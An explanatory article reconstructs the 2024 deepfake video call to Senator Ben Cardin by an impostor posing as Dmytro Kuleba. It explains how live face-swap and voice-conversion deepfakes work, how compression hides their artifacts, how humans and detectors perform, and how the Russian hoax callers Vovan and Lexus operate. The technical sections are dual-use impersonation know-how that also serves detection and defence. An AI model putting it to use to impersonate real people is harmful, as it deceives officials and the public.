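# The 2024 deepfake video call to Senator Ben Cardin by an impostor posing as Dmytro Kuleba

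## The call, from the first email to the warning from the State Department

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed Cardin on missile strikes into Russia and then on the coming US election. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

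The impostor probably used a deepfake, which is video, images or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The approach was also social engineering, which means getting access, information or statements by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines.

Most of what the public knows about the call comes from a warning that Nicolette Llewellyn, the director of the Office of Senate Security, sent to Senate offices on Monday, September 23 ("the Senate notice"). Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* was the first published account of the notice, and AP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes* has the longest extracts.

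Llewellyn named Kuleba in the notice but did not name the "senator". Three anonymous people briefed on the matter identified Cardin to Punchbowl News, and two anonymous Senate officials identified him to the New York Times, whose reporting European Pravda relays in *US Senator called by deepfake former Ukrainian foreign minister* (2024). Cardin then confirmed part of the story in a statement, saying that "a malign actor" had tried to talk to him "by posing as a known individual". He did not mention Kuleba or Ukraine.

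### Cardin, Kuleba and the missile dispute

Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee since September 2023. He took over after prosecutors indicted his predecessor, Bob Menendez, on bribery charges, News From The States reported. At the time of the call, he was a few months from retiring after 18 years in the Senate.

Kuleba became foreign minister in March 2020 and held the post through the first two and a half years of Russia's full-scale invasion. He resigned during a cabinet reshuffle and left office on September 5, 2024. The Washington Post reported, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes, that he had built strong ties with American lawmakers and senior officials since 2022 and that many of them had come to know his mannerisms.

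The caller's question about missiles was under active debate that month. Ukraine had American ATACMS ballistic missiles, with an estimated range of 300 kilometres, and French-British Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, which reach up to 550 kilometres and incorporate US components or licensed technology. Since May the White House had allowed Ukraine to use American weapons only for limited strikes just across the border. Liang (2024) describes the September debate in *Ukraine Presses Request To Use U.S.-Origin Long-Range Missiles*. On September 6 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy renewed his request for permission to strike deep inside Russia. On September 12 Vladimir Putin warned that granting it would make the countries supplying the missiles "parties to the war in Ukraine". The next day President Biden discussed the request with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, who reportedly argued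 for it, but Biden announced no change. US officials also doubted the military value of deeper strikes. A Pentagon spokesperson pointed out that the Russian aircraft dropping glide bombs on Ukraine were out of ATACMS range.

Cardin's support for the strikes was already public. On September 11 he released a statement saying that "the time has come to ease restrictions" on Ukraine's use of American weapons. CNN's *Pressure builds on Biden from within his own party* (2024) treated the statement as a sign of Democratic impatience with the president. Patricia Zengerle of Reuters reported that he said much the same at a committee hearing that day. He repeated the position when he met Zelenskyy at the UN General Assembly, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chair Cardin Leads Bipartisan Senate Delegation in Meeting with Ukrainian President Zelenskyy*.

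On November 17, as Russia deployed thousands of North Korean troops, Biden relented and authorized Ukraine to fire ATACMS deeper into Russia (ABC News, *Biden authorizes Ukraine to use US-supplied long-range missiles for deeper strikes*). But under President Trump, the Pentagon set up a review procedure that kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS at targets in Russia from late spring 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. The administration later loosened that control, according to the Journal's account in To Vima's *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles*.

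The caller's other subject was the November 5 presidential election between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then about six weeks away. The war was an election issue, and Trump was promising to end the fighting quickly while mostly avoiding saying whether he wanted Ukraine to win.

### The approach

On Thursday, September 19, Cardin's office received an email from someone posing as Kuleba, who asked to speak with the senator over Zoom. The Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator* (2024) attributes the date to the New York Times. The office believed the sender was Kuleba. The published extracts from the notice don't mention any check on the sender before the call.

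The request for a call looked ordinary because Cardin had met Kuleba before, and a Ukrainian diplomat had good reason to contact the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee while the White House was weighing the missile request. Kuleba's resignation two weeks earlier probably helped too, though this is an inference and nobody involved has said so. He would have lost his ministry email account and the staff who used to arrange his calls, so an unfamiliar address or a personal request that bypassed the embassy would not have seemed strange. Either might have raised questions if he had still been minister.

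R. David Edelman, who led cyber security policy in the White House for years, told AP that the scheme was a "sophisticated intelligence operation". He said the people behind it "recognized the existing relationship between these two parties" and knew how the two might interact, including "timing, mode, and how they communicate". He considered the operation close to the cutting edge because it combined this traditional intelligence work with AI.

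Edelman was judging from outside the investigation, and anyone who followed the news could have learned much of what he lists, including Kuleba's dealings with Washington, his resignation and the missile dispute. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*, people who practise social engineering typically begin by gathering public information about their target. How Cardin and Kuleba usually got in touch would be harder to find out, and knowing it would suggest a source beyond the news. But by 2024 an email proposing a Zoom call was about the most common way to set up a meeting, so an impostor could have chosen it without inside knowledge.

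### The call

Llewellyn wrote that the connection "was consistent in appearance and sound to past encounters" with Kuleba, and that the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability". The people on the call were comparing from memory, over a video link, and had no reason yet to look for flaws. Still, some of them had met Kuleba, which made them harder to fool than the targets of most fakes.

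The impostor asked, "Do you support long range missiles into Russian territory?" and added, "I need to know your answer." According to the notice, Cardin and his staff then sensed that "something was off". The caller went on to ask "politically charged questions in relation to the upcoming election". Llewellyn did not quote these questions, at least in the extracts that reached the press, but she thought the caller was "likely trying to bait the senator into commenting on a political candidate".

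The impostor's script was poor. Diplomats do not usually demand a yes or no from a senator whose support they need, and Cardin had already answered the missile question in a September 11 statement that the real Kuleba would almost certainly have seen.

Cardin and his staff hung up and quickly contacted the State Department, which "verified it was not Kuleba". FOX 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call* reported that the Capitol Police had confirmed an attempt to impersonate a foreign official. People briefed on the investigation told Punchbowl News that the FBI had taken up the case, and some of them suspected Russia. Kuleba himself blamed "Russian pranksters".

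### When it happened

Neither Cardin's statement nor the quoted parts of the notice give the day of the call, but it took place between Thursday, September 19, when the email arrived, and the morning of Monday, September 23, when Llewellyn sent her notice. The check with the State Department also happened in that period, since she reported the department's answer in the notice.

Asia Financial's *‘Deepfake’ of Ukrainian Official Targets Top US Senator*, which followed the New York Times story of Thursday, September 26, places the call "last week", which would rule out Monday, September 23. Ukrainian News Agency's *Fake Kuleba calls US senator and asks about long-range weapons* dates the incident to September 19. That is possible, but a committee chair would have had to clear time within hours of the request, and the agency may have treated the email and the call as one event.

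The sequence, then, is this:

- **September 5:** Kuleba leaves office.
- **September 11:** Cardin publicly calls for looser limits on Ukraine's strikes.
- **September 19:** The email reaches Cardin's office.
- **September 19 to 23:** The call takes place, and the State Department confirms that the caller was not Kuleba (dates inferred).
- **September 23, morning:** Llewellyn sends the Senate notice.
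- **September 25, evening:** Punchbowl News publishes its report and Cardin issues his statement.

The last entry is based partly on the timestamp of Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024). The article was published at 12:14 a.m. UTC on September 26 (8:14 p.m. on September 25 in Washington) and already mentions both the report and the statement. The report probably came first, since a representative for Cardin had declined to comment for it.

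### Where the accounts disagree

Cardin's version of the call is more flattering to him than Llewellyn's. He said he ended the call "after immediately becoming clear" that the person was not who they claimed to be. Read literally, this means he recognized the impostor at once. Llewellyn described a convincing likeness, then a strange question that raised suspicion, then more questions before the call ended. Two Senate aides also told the Washington Post anonymously that Cardin "grew suspicious" as the conversation went on.

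Llewellyn's slower version is more believable. Llewellyn wrote it within days of the call, for security staff who needed to know how well the fake had worked, while Cardin was speaking to the public on the evening the press revealed that he had taken the call. But Cardin's sentence is clumsy, and he may have meant only that he hung up as soon as he was sure, in which case the two accounts are consistent. The length of the call would help to decide between these readings, but neither account gives it.

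The accounts also differ on smaller points. The two aides in the Post's report linked Cardin's suspicion to the election questions, while in the notice it begins with the missile question. Fox News reported several emails asking for a "one-on-one conversation", but Cardin was evidently not alone on the call, since by Llewellyn's account he and his staff noticed the problem and ended the call.

More consequentially, three publications misreported what the caller wanted. Asia Financial described the call as an attempt to get sensitive information about Russia. The following year NOTUS, a Washington news site, wrote that the caller had sought sensitive information about the 2024 election from Cardin, and The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* described the target as sensitive information about Ukrainian weaponry. None of these accounts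 matches the notice. In the only question that the press quoted from it, the caller asked for an opinion that Cardin had already published. Llewellyn thought that the caller wanted Cardin to comment on a candidate. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, similarly told FOX 5 DC that the aim was to manipulate Cardin "into saying things that could be detrimental".

The mistake may have come from general remarks about the technology. Espreso's *Deepfake impersonator of Ukrainian official targets U.S. senator in fake Zoom call* (2024), which summarizes the New York Times story, mentions a fear that deepfakes could be used to influence US politics or extract sensitive information. That fear is about future calls, but readers could easily mistake it for a description of this one. A separate cybersecurity alert that senior Senate aides received that week could have had the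 same effect, since it described such calls as attempts to discredit the victim or "gain additional information".

Summaries in the Kyiv Independent and Espreso, and GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*, also say that the State Department confirmed the call was a deepfake, which it is not known to have established. Llewellyn wrote only that the department had verified that the caller was not Kuleba, which it could have done by phoning Kuleba. In early reports, Punchbowl's sources believed that AI had "likely" recreated the voice, and the Post wrote that the impostor was "probably" using deepfake technology. Neither Llewellyn nor Cardin, in the words that the press quoted, cited a forensic examination of the call. The evidence for a deepfake is that people who had dealt with Kuleba before saw his face and heard his voice, and that the caller could respond to them.

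## How a face and voice can be faked during a live call

If the person who called Cardin used AI, they most likely used a live deepfake, which software generates during the call so that the impostor can hold a conversation. A live deepfake usually combines a face swap with voice conversion. The face swap replaces the impostor's face with someone else's in each frame of video, while keeping the impostor's movements. Voice conversion makes the impostor sound like someone else, while keeping the words and timing.

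### Swapping the face

For each frame from the camera, the software finds the impostor's face and tracks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, to work out the pose and expression. A neural network then generates the target's face with the same pose and expression, and ideally the same gaze and lighting. Early systems needed separate training for every pair of people, but some later ones need only a picture of the target, according to Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*.

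The last step is to blend the generated face into the original frame. Luo and colleagues use a soft mask for this. The new face fully covers the middle of the old one and fades out towards the edges, which avoids a visible seam.

Everything outside the mask is still the impostor's, including the shoulders, the room and most of the hair, so it helps if the impostor already looks somewhat like the target. When Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) staged live face swaps for *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, they matched impostors to targets by gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in those traits most reliably spoil a swap. The head movements and expressions also come from the impostor, so a face swap would not have supplied Kuleba's familiar mannerisms.

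In face reenactment, the software takes existing footage of the target and makes the face copy the impostor's expressions and movements, as *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (2024) explains. The hair, clothes and background are therefore the target's own.

### Converting the voice

Voice conversion depends on separating what a person says from the sound of their voice. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with three networks. The first turns incoming speech into a continuous description of its words and intonation, with little information about who is speaking. The second captures the character of the target's voice from a short recording. The third combines the two into new speech, 20 milliseconds at a time.

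Li and colleagues try to preserve the speaker's intonation because speech sounds flat without it. An impostor who wants to sound like Kuleba therefore has to imitate his rhythm and emphasis without help from the software.

### Thirty-three milliseconds per frame

Video at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Luo and colleagues timed seven face-swapping methods on a single consumer graphics card. The fastest handled 28.6 frames a second, or 35 milliseconds each, with a delay of 50 milliseconds. That is nearly fast enough, but methods of this type usually treat each frame separately, so the face can flicker. Their own method follows the original lighting and expressions more closely and stays stable for up to ten minutes. It runs at 21 frames a second, but with a delay of 1.8 seconds because it generates frames in batches. Four other methods managed fewer than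 two frames a second, too slow for a live call.

Voice conversion has its own delays. The system in *RT-VC* (2025) has a total delay of 61.4 milliseconds, made up of 32 waiting for a little of the upcoming speech, 15 waiting for the next piece to arrive, and 14.4 computing. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) processes longer pieces of 160 milliseconds and has a total delay of 211.5. Li and colleagues reduced the waiting time to 20 milliseconds, compared with 40 to 60 in earlier systems, excluding computing time.

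The lip movements also have to match the sound. If the face is 50 milliseconds late and the voice is 61 milliseconds late, they are only 11 milliseconds apart, about a third of a video frame. With the face that runs 1.8 seconds late, the impostor would have to delay the voice to match, so every answer would be just as late. On a call supposedly from Ukraine, people might blame the delay on a bad connection.

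### Visible faults, and how compression hides them

When the software cannot keep up, it has to drop frames or fall behind. Dropped frames make the video stutter, and if the picture falls behind the sound, the lips no longer match the words.

Other faults appear when the picture is hard to generate. In profile, half the tracked points are hidden, and the face can look less like the target. When a hand passes in front of the face, the software can replace the wrong pixels and smear or cut off the fingers. If the light in the room changes but the generated face does not, the face stops matching the neck. Luo and colleagues saw pronounced errors in lighting and head pose even with a slow method that reproduced the target's identity well.

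An ordinary video call avoids most of these difficulties because the caller sits still in steady light and faces the camera. Compression then removes fine detail to save bandwidth, along with many of the remaining traces. According to *DiffFake* (2025), strong compression largely destroys the artifacts that detectors look for. The measured effect varies a lot. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), heavy compression reduced detectors' performance by an average of 7.5% when they judged whole videos. In *SynthForensics* (2026), which used wholly AI-generated videos of people, the performance of the best face-based detectors fell by 25 to 40 percentage points on one set of videos.

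A viewer has the same problem as the software. Blur around the jaw could come from a face swap or from bad wifi.

### How easy this was in 2024, and how easy it is now

Just after the Cardin call, Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, told AP that it had become "easier and easier" in the past few months to combine live video and audio deepfakes. Earlier versions had obvious flaws, she said, such as awkward lip movements and people blinking in reverse. Siwei Lyu, who studies AI at the University at Buffalo, said that "anyone with some kind of malicious intent" could now carry out such an attack.

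Lyu's view is in tension with Edelman's description of the operation as close to the cutting edge, and the research supports Lyu on the technology. Firc and colleagues tested two publicly available face-swap tools and cite 2023 releases of both, so this kind of software was public a year before the call. A convincing imitation of Kuleba is therefore weak evidence that the operation was well funded.

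According to Firc and colleagues, an attacker in 2026 needs one public photo, a consumer graphics card and minutes of preparation. People also share ready-made face models of public figures online. The better methods are now fast enough for live use too. The one from Luo and colleagues runs more than ten times as fast as the model it is based on.

### Did Cardin's caller use AI?

The evidence is circumstantial because no recording of the call or forensic report on it appears to be public. The Guardian's *US senator targeted by deepfake caller posing as Ukrainian diplomat* (2024) quotes slightly more of the Senate notice, in which Llewellyn wrote that the Zoom call "appeared to be a live audio-video connection". She was describing what Cardin and his staff saw and heard, and they could not see how the impostor produced it.

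European politicians blamed deepfakes for two earlier sets of hoax calls, in which someone poses as a known person to draw out statements. Both claims were called into doubt, which is good reason to be careful about attributing this call to a deepfake.

In spring 2021 a man posing as Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, spoke by video with politicians from several countries. The Latvian network LTV broadcast an interview with him on April 21 and retracted it within hours. Meduza (2021) reported that the impostor had used deepfake technology. The chair of Latvia's foreign affairs committee and his Lithuanian and Estonian counterparts jointly warned about such technology.

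The callers, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, then gave a different account in The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*. They said that Stolyarov played Volkov using makeup and unclear camera angles, and that the picture Volkov himself took for a deepfake came from a real video of him. Hoax callers are not reliable sources, but The Verge saw Stolyarov on a video call and agreed that he looked somewhat like Volkov. The pair also said they chose Volkov partly because few Western politicians knew what he looked or sounded like.

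In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Vienna, Madrid and Budapest spoke to a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's city government said that "apparently, it is a deepfake", according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). The German journalist Daniel Laufer compared published images of the call with a real interview Klitschko had given that April. Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* that five images matched frames of the interview exactly, including the facial expressions and the background. Laufer also found no distortion around the moving head. He suggested that the callers had cut the interview into snippets and reassembled them during the conversation. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science, agreed that the call was not a proper deepfake.

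The South Tyrolean news site stol.it offered another explanation, that the callers used the same interview but had software match the lip movements to their words in real time. That would be a deepfake, but not a face swap. The matching expressions Laufer found are evidence against this explanation, but they come from only five images of a half-hour call. The impostor had also asked to speak Russian through a German interpreter, although the real Klitschko speaks fluent German. Using an interpreter would have made poorly matched lip movements much harder to notice.

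Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) notes that two Russian comedians claimed responsibility for the calls. ISD's *Vovan and Lexus* (2022) identifies them as Kuznetsov and Stolyarov, the pair behind the Volkov impersonation.

AI is a better explanation for the Cardin call than either low-tech method, at least for the voice, although the impostor could have been a gifted mimic. A look-alike would have had to resemble Kuleba in face and voice, in front of people who had dealt with him. Re-edited footage would have had to fit pointed questions about missiles and the American election, and the published accounts do not mention an interpreter. Whether the picture was a face swap, a reenactment or real footage with altered lips is unknown.

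With a recording, investigators could settle much of this. They could search Kuleba's published interviews for the same clothes and background, as Laufer did with Klitschko's. They could also check whether the lips matched sentences the impostor could not have planned, and whether the edge of the face stayed intact when he turned his head. Pre-cut footage would match the conversation only by luck, so even without a recording, Cardin's staff could help by saying whether the man on screen visibly reacted to them, for example by nodding at the right moment or stopping when someone interrupted.

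### How well people detect fakes

People are better than chance at spotting deepfakes, but not by enough to rely on. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people's overall accuracy was 55.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

More recent experiments found higher accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants made 780 judgments of recorded videos. They correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos, and were equally confident about both. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes a task closer to Cardin's, in which 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named. They were right 81% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

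Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments of real and fake voices from 1,768 people in an online game. Participants recognized 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 study with the same design. But they recognized only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%, so listeners had become more suspicious but no better at telling real voices from fakes.

These participants knew that some clips were fake, and in the voice game they could replay a clip as often as they liked. Cardin had neither advantage, but he could talk to the caller. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people detect a live deepfake in conversation, so the figures from recorded clips are only a rough guide to his chances of spotting the fake.

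### How well software detects them

Software can be much better than people at detecting fakes when the material is familiar. The detector in Müller and Choong's study classified 94.5% of the voice clips correctly, but it is weaker on new kinds of fake.

Researchers often measure deepfake detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 50%. In *DF26* (2026), two video detectors scored 94.3% and 92.3% on the *Celeb-DF++* collection but only 49.8% and 63.1% on newer AI-generated videos. The drop shows how quickly a detector can go out of date, although the newer videos were not live face swaps. In an earlier test on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake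 Detection* (2026).

Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if it screened every call, because fakes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, and that one call in 1,000 is fake. Among 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

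The same detector is far more useful when someone already suspects a call. If one in ten suspicious calls is fake, about 68% of its alarms are correct. A Senate office would benefit more from using it to check suspicious calls than to screen every meeting.

### Making the caller do something difficult

A detector can use a challenge-response test, which asks the caller to do something that a live deepfake handles badly. Firc and colleagues ran 108 sessions with six volunteers, 36 genuine and 72 with a live face swap. Each volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

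The same detector did much better during the actions, with an AUC of 98.8%, compared with 87.8% while the volunteers held still. Actions also typically took about a second longer to complete with the face swaps, partly because of processing delay.

Covering the face made fakes from one of the two tools harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 91% to 84%. This is probably because the tool had a setting that recognizes objects in front of the face and leaves them unaltered, though the researchers did not test it with the setting off. Tests that expose fakes now may become much less effective as the tools change.

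The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11%). If one call in 1,000 were fake, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Six volunteers are too few to give reliable error rates for the public.

Active illumination doesn't require the caller to do anything. The detector varies the light from the caller's screen and checks whether the face brightens and darkens to match. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) notes that room light and makeup can interfere. It instead proposes displaying a pattern on the shared screen and looking for its reflection in the caller's eyes, which the live deepfakes of the time could not reproduce.

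Later researchers looked for other physical clues. The detector in *Shaking the Fake* (2024) makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs as it should. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a way to spot a fake by estimating where on the screen the caller is looking.

### Why the questions gave the caller away

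Software can change an impostor's face and voice, but the impostor still has to decide what to say. Cardin and his staff saw the face through compressed video and could compare it only with their memory of earlier meetings, but they could check the questions against everything they knew about Kuleba. A former foreign minister had no obvious reason to get a senator to talk about an American candidate, and the aides quoted in Stars and Stripes thought the election questions were out of character.

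The false Klitschko also aroused suspicion by what he said. The first 15 minutes of his call with Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, were unremarkable, her spokesperson told DW. Giffey became suspicious when he accused Ukrainian refugees of cheating the benefits system and asked her to help send men back to serve in Ukraine. The mayor of Budapest ended his call after "several strange, suspiciously provocative questions", Meyer reported.

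An impostor who wants an embarrassing answer eventually has to ask for it, and that is when he is most likely to step out of character. One who wanted only routine information could avoid that risk. Some targets never notice. The mayor of Vienna was so sure he had spoken to Klitschko that he issued a press release about the call. People who stay fooled don't report the call, so strange questions probably expose impostors less often than the known cases suggest.

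## Who was behind the call, and what the caller wanted

More than two years after the call, no US agency appears to have publicly named a suspect or charged anyone. The FBI declined to comment when the story broke, according to NBC News reporting in the AI Incident Database, and Cardin's office refused to say more because of the investigation. No recording has surfaced, and nobody seems to have claimed responsibility.

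No one has published a finding, with evidence, of who carried out the operation. There are only opinions, most of them from the week the story broke.

### The suspicions

People briefed on the investigation told Punchbowl News that the Russian government could be responsible, based on the questions the caller asked. Punchbowl reported no technical evidence from them, such as where the email came from or who had connected to the Zoom call. The questions suggest whose interests the caller served, but they don't show who employed him.

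Stars and Stripes reported that Kuleba was "99 percent sure" that "Russian pranksters" had made the call. He had not been on the call, and the published parts of his statement give no evidence for this. He may have had good reason to suspect hoax callers, though, because the government he served in had dealt with a similar case. In September 2022 Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow, warned that someone was using a deepfake of him on video calls. McFaul told AFP that the impostor had appeared live in calls to many people in the Ukrainian government, according to the text on CISO2CISO. He called the deepfake "a new Russian weapon of war", but later said he wasn't entirely sure who was behind it. *Deepfakes are Russia's new 'weapon of war'* left open whether pranksters or spies were responsible.

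FOX 5 DC reported that anonymous intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran. Senator Warner named the same three countries when he told the station that foreign governments "will continue to try to meddle". Warner was describing a general threat, and the sources may have been too, since US intelligence was watching those three countries most closely before the election.

On September 23, the day of the Senate notice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its assessment of that threat, *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). It identified Russia as the biggest producer of AI-generated text, images, audio and video about the election, which was consistent with a wider Russian effort to help Trump and damage Harris. Iran was using AI to write social media posts and fake news articles. China was using it to inflame American political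 disputes, but not in any specific operation to change the election's outcome. ODNI also judged that AI had sped up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them.

The update does not mention the Cardin call or live impersonation, so it is context rather than evidence about this caller. It does make Russia a more natural suspect than China or Iran, neither of which had an obvious reason to ask a senator about missile strikes on Russian territory.

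### How Vovan and Lexus work

Kuleba did not name the pranksters in the quoted parts of his statement, but the best-known Russian pair are Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, who call themselves Vovan and Lexus. They posed as Volkov and claimed responsibility for the fake Klitschko calls. They have made hoax calls to famous people for more than a decade and call their current work "prank journalism".

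Vovan and Lexus begin by choosing an identity that will get them through to the target, often a Ukrainian or allied official. If one fails, they may try another. In November 2022, hours after a missile killed two people in Poland, they called President Andrzej Duda's office as the prime minister of Lithuania, and Duda refused to talk. They then got through as President Macron of France, they told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in *Вован и Лексус* (2026).

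Sometimes a genuine official introduces them, which does more to establish trust than a good likeness. In autumn 2026, three OpenAI employees who work on national security spent 17 minutes on a video call with the pair, who were posing as Ukrainian officials. The impostors used the identity of Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, according to *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026). *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the pair had first contacted a senior Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, who offered to set up the meeting.

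Once they have someone on the line, they start with reasonable remarks and make them steadily more outlandish. They treat evasive answers as agreement and sometimes cut parts of the recording, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gallows humour*. RFE/RL's *Russian Prankster Posing As African Union Leader Reaches German Vice Chancellor* reported that in 2023 Germany's economy ministry said the pair's published recording of a call with Vice Chancellor Robert Habeck did not match accounts of the conversation.

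Russian media then spread the result. The pair have had shows on the Kremlin-controlled channel NTV and, since the full-scale invasion, on the state-run Channel One. Russians they trick can face serious consequences. In December 2023 they recorded the novelist Boris Akunin expressing support for Ukraine when he thought he was talking to Zelenskyy and Ukraine's culture minister. Major bookshops stopped selling Akunin's books, and prosecutors charged him in his absence with "justifying terrorism".

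### The calls most like this one

The call to David Cameron, then British foreign secretary, was very similar and took place a few months earlier. In June 2024 the pair released a video of him talking to someone he took for Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's former president. Cameron discussed his conversations with Trump about military aid to Ukraine, DW reported. He also said that NATO would not invite Ukraine to join the following year because the US was opposed. The video showed a senior Western politician talking unguardedly about the war and an American candidate, which is apparently what Cardin's caller was looking for.

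In early 2025 the pair called Johann Wadephul, a German Christian Democrat who soon afterwards became foreign minister, claiming to speak for Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak. According to Harici, Wadephul told them he was open to giving Ukraine long-range Taurus missiles, which Chancellor Olaf Scholz had consistently refused to send. Cardin's caller had asked the same kind of question. Wadephul's answer was politically useful because it contradicted government policy.

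In March 2026, the pair called Greenland's foreign minister, Vivian Motzfeldt, with a similar purpose. They pressed her on whether Russia and China threatened Greenland, and a network of pro-Kremlin websites then discussed her answers.

They may also have called Cardin himself. Sputnik (2021) reported in April that the pair had reached him by posing as the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and the Ukrainian politician Oleksandr Merezhko. They suggested that he impose sanctions on Queen Elizabeth II over alleged racism in the royal family. According to the fuller text on Sawt Beirut International, Cardin replied that he needed more information and that the matter was best left to Britain. They then asked how many slaves he had on his "ranch" in Maryland, a question he dismissed as ridiculous.

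Sputnik's account of the 2021 call is probably true, although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and no independent report of the call seems to exist. Sputnik was describing a recording that the pair had just published, and the account makes Cardin look fairly good. If it is true, the pair already knew how to get a meeting with him by posing as a foreign minister. The published extracts from the Senate notice don't mention this earlier call.

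### Whether they work for the Kremlin

EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service that tracks Russian disinformation, argues that the pair's calls are part of the Kremlin's foreign influence operations. Its evidence is that the calls mostly target the Kremlin's opponents, that the published excerpts support Russian government positions, and that Russian state media promote them. The pair also raise money for supplies for Russian troops through their Telegram channel. In 2024 they received the Order of Friendship, a Russian state award.

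This is good evidence that they are useful to the Russian state and that the state rewards them, but not that officials choose their targets, write their questions or help with the calls. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an outlet run by exiled Russian journalists, found no evidence that they cooperated directly with the authorities, but it considered their state television show enough to remove any doubt that the presidential administration was coordinating their work. The show doesn't prove that, since a state broadcaster could have hired them simply because they were popular and reliably loyal.

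The pair deny working for the intelligence services. They told RIA Novosti that they work alone and at their own risk, and joked that if a secret service were involved, the approvals would keep the public waiting a long time for their recordings. Their denial is weak evidence, particularly in an interview with a state news agency. But the joke has a fair point behind it, because they make their name through publicity, while an intelligence service often needs to keep a deception secret.

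### Which explanation fits best

The questions fit Vovan and Lexus very well, since the pair have published calls with Western politicians about both long-range missiles and the American election. A Russian intelligence service could have wanted the same answers, but a professional service would probably have been less likely to demand an opinion the target had published about a week earlier. It would also have had less reason to push so hard, because an impostor who stays in character can call again, while Vovan and Lexus usually need only one usable conversation.

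Preparing the call would not have required a state either. Edelman thought the approach showed intelligence work, but the pair have arranged meetings with presidents and ministers for years. They also often pose as people who, like Kuleba, have left office. They posed as Poroshenko to Cameron, the former German chancellor Angela Merkel and the former French president François Hollande.

The separate alert to senior Senate aides that week described an active campaign against senators and their staff, in which impostors claimed to represent a foreign dignitary. If the Cardin call was part of it, the caller was trying several offices. Either an intelligence service or the pair might do that. In 2021 Kuznetsov said they wanted to make video pranks with "the largest number of deputies around the world", according to The Hill.

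The technique is harder to link to the pair because their methods vary and are poorly documented. They have used a look-alike and hired voice actors. When they called the Iranian exile Reza Pahlavi in 2026, Stolyarov appeared as a German adviser named Adolf, wearing a small false moustache. But Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that victims say the pair increasingly use deepfakes. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) reported that Deividas Matulionis, an adviser to Lithuania's president, thought AI had probably imitated the voice when they called him posing as Umerov. These are the impressions of people who were fooled and have an incentive to credit advanced technology. Lenta.ru's *Вован и Лексус высказались о правдивости ИИ* (2026) reported that the pair say neural networks help them in their work, without saying how.

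The best argument against the pair's involvement is that they never published a recording. Early silence would have meant little, but after two years a delay no longer explains the missing recording. Merkel's office said the pair called her on January 12, 2023, and they released excerpts on February 20, according to DW's *Russian pranksters posing as Ukraine's ex-leader call Merkel* (2023). They took about two months to release the Hollande call. In 2021 Kuznetsov also declined to discuss the Volkov hoax in detail before publishing it.

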